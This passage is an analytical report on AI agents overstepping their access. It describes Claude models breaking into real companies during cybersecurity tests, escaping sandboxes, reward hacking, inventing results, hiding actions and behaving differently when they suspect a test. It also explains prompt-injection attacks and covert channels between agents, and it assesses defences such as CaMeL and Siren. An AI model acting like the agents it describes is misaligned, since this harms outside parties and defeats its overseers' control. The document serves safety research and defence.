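The agents in these tests were allowed to use every tool they had, so the results show how readily agents seek more privilege, but not whether they would get past a control that blocked them. The instrumental argument is limited in the same way, because an agent may have an excellent reason to want the payroll records and no way to reach them. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, a reason to seek access raises the number of attempts, *m*, but not the chance, *p*, that each one succeeds.

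The argument gives a reason to doubt that capability, autonomy and access are independent in practice. Tighter access can make a task fail more often, and failure led most of these agents to turn to stronger tools. Higher autonomy gives an agent more time to run into obstacles and more chances to look for a way round them. Greater capability may make an agent either more or less likely to seek access. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them, but a more skilled agent can also finish more tasks with the access it already has.

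Deployers can reduce this pressure without loosening the limits by making the narrow tools more reliable. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes over-privileged choices in 63.4% of tasks when its narrow tools fail at first and in 6.1% when they work. An agent with the same rates would make such choices in about 12% of tasks if the tools failed in one task in ten, and in about 7% if they failed in one in 100. In nearly all of the remaining cases, the narrow tools worked, so making them more reliable wouldn't help. The deployer would have to remove the high-privilege tools or train the agent not to choose them.

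## Do more capable agents overstep more often?

A deployer who switches to a more capable model needs to know whether the new agent will overstep more often than the old one.

An agent oversteps when it uses access or takes an action that its task or operator did not allow. How often this happens depends partly on the agent's capability, because it can't exploit a gap in its restrictions that it never finds, and partly on its propensity, which is how often it does something it is able to do. The container tests described earlier measured capability, because the researchers told the models to escape. To measure propensity, researchers have to leave a gap and see whether the agent exploits it without being told to.

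Anthropic gives reasons to expect that more capable agents could overstep either more or less often. A more capable model is less likely to misunderstand its situation and make plain mistakes, but it is better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around limits that nobody had spelled out. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so that they could decrypt its answer key. A much weaker model could not have identified the benchmark and decrypted the key, however inclined it was to try.

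*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the best aligned Anthropic had released and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It gives three reasons for the greater risk: the model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people supervise it less because it works well alone. All three could be true even if the model did not overstep more often.

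### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs.

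In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic had left out the filters that normally block hacking, but the models had been through their usual safety training. Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape.

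The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company shared its name with a real company's website, and when the model couldn't solve the exercise, it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
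- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
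- **An internal research model**, the newest of the three, lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise, it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

The models seem to improve steadily from oldest to newest. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two appeared in only one run each.

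In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation in which it replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the best behaviour in the July comparison may have been mostly luck.

Anthropic had also missed an incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside party's machine and read someone's personal information. That brought the total to four incidents and seven runs.

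Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that incidents this serious were rare at Anthropic, though Claude did the second stage of the search and people could have checked only a small part of it.

### Can better models read a situation correctly?

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September it no longer accepted that explanation and instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

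Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but seldom did so when this would have meant stopping.

In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's October study of the attack on a software maintainer, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person didn't lower the rate of attack.

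These experiments suggest that better models will not overstep less simply because they understand more. Understanding helps only if the model acts on it, and Mythos 5 often did not. But when it was told unmistakably that a server was live on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

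The models also differed in what stopped them. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence made no difference. Its rate of action against the company fell from 69% to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction to stay away. The research model stopped in every replay within four turns of losing its target when its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty.

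A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that runs for hours may therefore need its limits repeated, and a short test could overstate how well an instruction would work over a long task.

### Rates by model

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outside company. In other scenarios, the agent had ordinary software work that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

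| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column rises or falls steadily with capability. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, had the lowest rate of severe harm in those exercises. Yet Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model from the same line, had the highest rate of attempted escapes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to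 leave its sandbox, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 is the most useful, because Mythos 5.1 is more capable and overstepped much less in both tests. Opus 5 also did better than Mythos 5, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of rising capability, since Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.

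The rate of attempted escapes fell across three Opus models, but then rose from 35% with Opus 4.8 to 59% with the stronger Mythos 5. The rate of severely harmful actions doubled between the same two models. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal a problem this severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that propensities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

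The exact percentages deserve less weight than the large differences. Another AI system ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably made the rates higher than they would be in a fixed test. A rate of zero in a test also doesn't mean that the behaviour never happens. Anthropic reports that during external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

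The ranking also changes with the situation. Anthropic placed each model in the middle of the original incidents and looked at its next step. When Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 always declined to continue from there. When the research model had started on neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost always continued, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. A single number for each model's propensity to overstep would hide differences between situations that are as large as the differences between models.

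### Changing propensity while capability stays the same

Models differ in both skill and training, so comparing them can't show which of the two causes a change in overstepping. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. All 80 came from Anthropic's real training work, where people or monitoring systems had identified them as flawed.

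Anthropic then gave the resulting model a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy steps so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table ever did. The sample was small, so the retrained model's true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, but it is clearly above zero. Training had changed what the model was willing to do, and this didn't require making it better at hacking.

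This result fits the explanation that agents seek access out of habit because training rewarded similar behaviour. It also suggests how a race for capability could indirectly make overstepping more common. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some flawed environments got through even after that. Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the incidents, but it has not found a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

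Operators can also change an agent's propensity to overstep without retraining it. OpenAI cut break-ins more than a hundredfold by using its commercial coding product's instructions and software, while the models stayed as skilled as before. Both changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Still, a break-in rate measured in a bare research environment may greatly overstate the rate in a finished product, and a company that builds its own software around a model can't assume it will get the product's lower rate.

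### What agents do with an open door

O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that Anthropic designed to measure agents' propensity to escape a sandbox during routine work. Siren gives an agent an ordinary task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Escaping a weak sandbox takes less skill, so the result depends more on whether the agent tries to escape.

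The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may be urgent or involve searching for something, but it never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so that nothing real is at risk. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

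Anthropic distinguishes between an agent reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 did the last of these in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

Capability was rising over the same period. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test it reported. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. Yet the rate of misuse fell at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and the newest models, which is the best evidence so far that greater capability doesn't have to bring more overstepping.

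*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. At most about 8% of these attempts ended in misuse, based on the highest misuse rate and the lowest rate of reaching outside. That low rate is reassuring if the sandbox is meant to prevent damage, but if it is meant to keep medical records from the agent, a look outside may already be a breach.

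Agents may try to reach outside their sandbox partly because nobody has told them where its limits are. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked access, these attempts fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The sandbox was no stronger than before, so the drop came entirely from a change in the agents' propensity to overstep.

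Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, though its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries helped. The company now also runs Siren before releasing each new Claude model, to help decide which behaviours to address. This is a sensible use of the test, but Siren will become less informative over time if developers correct the specific behaviours it detects and miss similar ones elsewhere.

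### When the agent suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the measured rates are harder to trust. In the institute's October study, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often wrote that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could be due to better behaviour, more suspicion of being tested, or both.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity during behavioural tests and scores, from 1 to 10, how much this awareness affects what they do. A score of 6 or more means that it appears to have shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The article mainly criticises Anthropic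 for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

It is hard to guess whether an agent that suspects a test will take more care or less. If it takes more, it will look safer than it is. But it may take less, because it thinks that nobody real can be hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The research model never stopped its attack when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the internet was simulated, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real.

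In tests like these, a model's awareness that it is being tested may make the measured rate of overstepping too high. But a model that is careless in simulations can still cause harm outside them, because it may mistake the real world for a simulation. Mythos 5 made this mistake with the real internet.

Awareness could explain all the improvement in Siren only if it prevented about 94% of the misuse that would otherwise have happened, turning a true misuse rate of 25.8% into a measured rate of 1.6%. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is well below this, but it comes from different tests and counts only cases in which investigators could link awareness to a choice. Some of the improvement is probably real, but it is uncertain how much would carry over to ordinary work.

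### Low rates and large numbers

Reports from outside controlled tests show that agents from several developers overstep, but not how often. METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped sandboxes or gave themselves more permissions, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

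Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents requires knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. The count also depends on how carefully people looked for incidents. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations its models had broken into, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic's July review does give the total number of runs, but the resulting rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure propensity either. Most of those runs may never have given the model a reason to attack anything outside the exercise, and four of the six came from one badly designed test. In the simulation built to recreate such conditions, Mythos 5 did serious harm 82% of the time. The low overall rate therefore depends heavily on how rarely those conditions arose.

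Deployers need to consider how many opportunities an agent has to overstep, as well as how often it takes them. Suppose that one task in 10,000 gives an agent an opening like those in Siren. A company runs a million tasks a month with an agent that misuses openings as often as Mythos 5 did. It then switches to a newer model that misuses 1% of them and, because that model is much more useful, runs 30 million tasks a month.

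| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 30 million |
| Openings, at one in 10,000 tasks | 100 | 3,000 |
| Share of openings misused | 25.8% | 1% |
| Expected cases of misuse per month | about 26 | 30 |

The newer model is about 26 times less likely to misuse an opening, but the company has slightly more cases than before. If the company had stayed at a million tasks, it would have expected one case a month instead of 26. There would still be a 63% chance of at least one case in any month, if each opening is independent.

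The number of tasks and the frequency of openings are invented, but growth in use is a realistic concern. Anthropic points out that companies run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Agents probably encounter such openings less often in ordinary work, but there is far more of that work.

A more capable agent may also find more openings in the same environment. If the newer model in the example found ten times as many, it would produce 300 cases a month at the same 1% propensity.

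## Can engineering keep the three controls separate?

If a new agent finds more ways around its access limits than the old one did, the deployer can hope that training has taught it not to use them, or can build an environment with fewer of them. Several engineering designs take the second approach. Each breaks a particular link between capability, autonomy and access, but each has a drawback, usually that the agent can get less done.

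### Three ways to isolate an agent

Anthropic isolates the agent differently in each of its three main products. In claude.ai, its chat service, the code that Claude writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear when the session ends. The code can't damage the user's computer because it never runs there, whichever model wrote it and whether or not anyone approved it. If the code escaped the container, it would endanger Anthropic's servers and other customers. This setup also prevents Claude from working directly on the user's files or keeping a workspace from one session to the next.

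Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the programmer's machine in a sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired programmer's approval or a persuasive planted instruction can lead to a command running without the sandbox. The limit on access therefore depends partly on how carefully commands are approved. Anthropic thought this workable because most Claude Code users are developers who can read the commands.

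Most people who use Claude Cowork can't judge whether the agent's commands are safe, so Anthropic gave it a sealed virtual machine with access only to the folder the user chose and a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. This design didn't depend on the user's judgement, but Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that runs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and servers the code can reach.

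Sealing the agent inside a virtual machine limits its access more tightly, but also makes it harder to supervise. The software many companies use to detect intrusions can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Cowork also keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a token that lasts for one session and carries fewer rights than the user's login. If a password never enters the virtual machine, then an attacker, a careless user or a model working around an obstacle can't send it out from there, however skilled the model is.

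When an agent has to use a service that requires a password, an intermediary outside the sandbox can add the password to each request it approves. This keeps the agent from stealing the password, but the agent may still do damage through an approved request, such as one that deletes a database's records.

Anthropic found that its own additions failed more often than the standard parts around them. Engineers have spent years attacking and repairing common virtual machine and container software, while new components have been tested mostly by their builders. The failures included the allowlist filter that let files leave Cowork and start-up code in Claude Code that acted on a project's settings before the programmer had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed the start-up code.

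Using well-tested parts is good advice, but a part's purpose and size may matter as much as its age. The virtual machine software in Dinaburg's test was standard, and the package server at OpenAI was another company's commercial product. That server's main job was to distribute software, but OpenAI also relied on it as part of a barrier. Firecracker, the small system that held in Dinaburg's test, is designed mainly for confinement.

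### Reaching a resource and acting on it

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats what the agent may do in those systems as a separate problem. CoSAI (2026) cites a case that ABC Australia reported in August. A consumer agent built on Claude was booking a gym class for its user and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The gym's system didn't check whose reservation a caller was cancelling. The agent had legitimate access to that system, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the cancellation.

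CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the item it affects and the conditions that apply. It adds that an agent that delegates work should pass on no more rights than it has.

Object-capability designs build this into how programs hold rights. "Capability" here means a token that carries a right, as in Hardy's remedy for the compiler. A program can use only the tokens it has received. It can pass a token on, or wrap it in an intermediary that forwards some requests and refuses the rest.

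Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a token for reading and writing one repository. The agent asks a helper agent to summarise the documentation, and passes it a token that can only read that folder. The helper can hand on the same token or a narrower one, but it can't hand on the right to write because it never received it. If *R*₀ is the set of rights the programmer passed on and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive from it, then

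*R*₀ ⊇ *R*₁ ⊇ *R*₂ ⊇ …

No agent in the chain can get more access than the programmer granted, however long the chain or capable the agents. This also solves the confused deputy problem, because the deputy acts only with the right that came with the request and has no broader right of its own to misuse. In the gym case, the agent would have held a token for its user's booking and none for anyone else's.

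The gym would have had to issue such tokens, though, so the agent's deployer couldn't have done this alone. CoSAI advises refusing the delegation if the service can't support the narrower right. That is safe, but it would cut agents off from services that offer only a login to the whole account.

Narrowing the rights passed down each delegation chain also doesn't stop an agent from combining rights from different chains. If one manager gives an agent a token to read the payroll and another gives it a token to send email, the agent can leak the payroll, although neither token alone would let it. Tokens also don't stop an agent from mistaking a stranger's text for its user's wishes.

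### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses that last problem by controlling which text can influence the agent's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
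2. A second model, which has no tools, reads material from outside and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter (software that carries out the program) stores each value with a label recording where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In one of their examples, the program reads a channel's messages, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An instruction planted in the messages can't add another step, because the planning model has already written the program and never reads the messages. The planted text could still make the second model return the wrong address, so the labels let a policy block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025)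 points out that a sandbox can't make that distinction, so if it permits email, it also permits a leak by email.

An ordinary agent's safety depends on how well its model resists being fooled by untrusted text. CaMeL's planning model doesn't need that resistance because it never reads such text.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on teams of agents, in which one agent divides the work and specialists carry it out. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and ran 949 attacks for each combination of model and defence. They left out the label policies, so the results show what separating the plan from the data achieves by itself. Multi-CaMeL, in the last column, is their extension of the design to teams.

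| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this test, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had none to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and an attacker who adapts might do better.

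Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from an industrial maintenance benchmark. Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to fix its plan before it sees any data. If a result shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Greater capability usually makes a limit harder to maintain, but here the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only 13.4 points, probably because they are better at anticipating what a task will need.

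*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt. With GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions, stopped all of the fixed attacks, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. CaMeL, which doesn't have to recognise planted instructions, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, reduced usefulness by at most seven points, though some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE.

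Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to the material the agent would read. Some requests specified everything, such as a change to a given address. Others named the action but left the details to a file ("Pay the bill"), and the most open told the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. The tasks differ in other ways too, but it seems that letting an agent decide more also gives attackers more influence over what it does.

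Progent, ROPE and a third design, DRIFT, largely remove this dependence, keeping attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. Progent and DRIFT do this partly by restricting the agent to read-only tools when a request is very open-ended, so an agent asked to complete the to-do list may read it without doing the tasks on it.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In a test with three agents, the coordinating agent included a summary of database records in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, including an instruction that the researchers had planted in the records. It then sent job applicants' details to an outside address, although no agent had broken its own rules.

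Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem in teams where agents call other agents as tools. Suppose a team has at least two agents and one of them uses a tool that returns untrusted text. If that agent has a subordinate, some ordinary request will make it include the text in the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, it can return the text, and the superior can include it in a second request to the same agent. Either way, untrusted text can influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that the agents can carry out such requests, which useful agents can.

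Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. It stopped the few attacks that had survived CaMeL, but lost a further 3.2 points on average on the maintenance tasks. The interpreter can still miss an indirect influence and leave a value labelled "trusted" when it depends on something untrusted. The guarantee also covers only teams in which requests go down a hierarchy and answers come back up. It doesn't cover agents that share storage, as OpenAI's did, or a message queue.

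CaMeLoT checks the entire plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that forbids agents to disconnect a computer from the network without approval from its incident staff. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent reaches it, so a plan with no approval step could run for hours and then fail. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a program called a model checker to examine every path through them. If a path reaches the disconnection without approval, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planning model, which tries again.

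This lets a deployer check a rule about autonomy before the agent does anything. The translation allows for paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. It can confirm only that the plan includes a request for approval, and can't affect how carefully anyone answers it.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. These agents keep up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading web page can still influence which branch the agent takes. Label policies help little here,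 because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

### A rule that ties autonomy to access

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) accepts that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection and limits what an agent can combine. It concerns three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent may have any two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it must not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives three examples:

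| Agent | Untrustworthy input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Yes, searches the web | Yes, has the user's details | Restricted: the user confirms each booking or payment |
| Research assistant | Yes, reads any website | Restricted: its browser has none of the user's logins | Yes, fills in forms |
| Internal coding agent | Restricted: only material from trusted authors | Yes, reaches live systems | Yes, changes them |

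The rule deliberately ties autonomy to access, whereas in ExxonMobil's scheme an agent's capability determined how much autonomy the company could allow. The rule lets an agent run unattended with seven of the eight possible combinations of the three properties. A deployer who wants more autonomy can remove one kind of access, even partway through a session. For example, the deployer can let an agent browse the web, then remove its ability to communicate before it opens internal records.

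Capability plays no part in the rule, which applies equally to a weak model and a strong one.

But an agent with all three properties relies on human supervision, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught only about one in seven planted commands. Meta warns that users may confirm things blindly. It also says the rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so the internal coding agent complies even though it can change live systems unattended. The rule is also based on the access a deployer intended to give, and an agent may gain more. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with the outside even though they weren't supposed to be able to.

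### Is containment enough?

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They write that the safety community has largely treated this year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, blaming the models' own goals and dispositions. Many security researchers draw a different lesson.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating an agent's model the way an operating system treats every program, as potentially hostile, with a small trusted component checking every action before it happens. An operating system blocks a forbidden request whether it comes from a bug, an attacker or the program's author. Information flowing where it shouldn't played a part in all eleven real attacks on agents that the paper reviews, and the model's good behaviour had not been enough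 to prevent them. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

Such a component can only enforce the policy it is given, and a policy is hard to write when an agent's needs change with every request. The paper acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant is an unsolved problem. The trusted software also has to be free of flaws that an attacker could use, and Schneier quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has "too much attack surface".

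In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mainly aims to assess other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he raises a problem with sandboxing agents one at a time. Personal agents that share email, chat and documents could pass on a planted instruction, much as OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents passed notes, and it could spread like a computer worm.

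Engineers could control the shared channels as well as the sandboxes. Multi-CaMeL does this for simple hierarchies, though nobody has yet extended its guarantee to email. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that narrowing a channel may not be enough. If two agents already share a code, *k* bits let one of them choose among 2^*k* prearranged actions for the other. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 actions, and a single bit could tell an accomplice whether to sell a company's shares. Reducing a leak to a few bits therefore may not reduce the harm. This is a theoretical argument about the worst case, and it is weaker if the agents have had no chance to agree on a code.

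OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack concludes that no single control is fully reliable, and that each security goal needs several controls that overlap and are independent of one another. Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose an agent has to get past three controls and has a probability *q* of defeating each one, and that a single flaw disables all three with probability *c*. The chance that it gets through is

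*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³.

If *q* is 1% and *c* is zero, the agent gets through one time in a million. If *c* is only 0.1%, it gets through about one time in a thousand, and strengthening the individual controls barely helps. OpenAI's set-up in July had such a shared weakness. The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other both depended on the package server.

The controls can also lose their independence over time. OpenAI notes that several small, apparently unrelated changes can open a gap in a company's defences, so it recommends continually using AI agents to attack them. CoSAI also wants deployers to test the sandbox before every run. After the attack, OpenAI required every job in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Even so, Green reports that in late September OpenAI paused further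 training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an external chatbot. OpenAI did catch that agent, which gives some support for using more than one layer of defence.

Others think safety has to depend partly on the model's dispositions. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between restricting what an AI can do and shaping its motivations. Carlsmith argues that the central problem with restriction is that advanced AIs might use strategies that people couldn't have come up with.

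Defenders of architectural limits can answer that nobody has to guess an agent's strategy for doing something it has no way to do. But this works only for things nobody needs the agent to do. A coding agent has to be able to change code, and a narrow access token can limit which repository it changes but can't ensure that the changes are good. Anthropic recommends designing the environment first and then steering the model, and says the model has to compensate where the environment can't set a limit.

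The newest Claude models' low rates of misuse in Siren suggest that better dispositions can make a real difference. But a low rate still produces failures when a company runs enough agents, and training can also raise the rate. OpenAI found that it had rewarded an agent for breaking into the place where a reference program was stored and copying the answer. It adds that people often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to reward in training.

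The deployer therefore partly decides how much depends on the model's dispositions. An agent that only reads public documents and writes to a scratch folder needs very little trust. If the same agent can release software unattended, no sandbox will block a harmful release that the agent's permissions allow.
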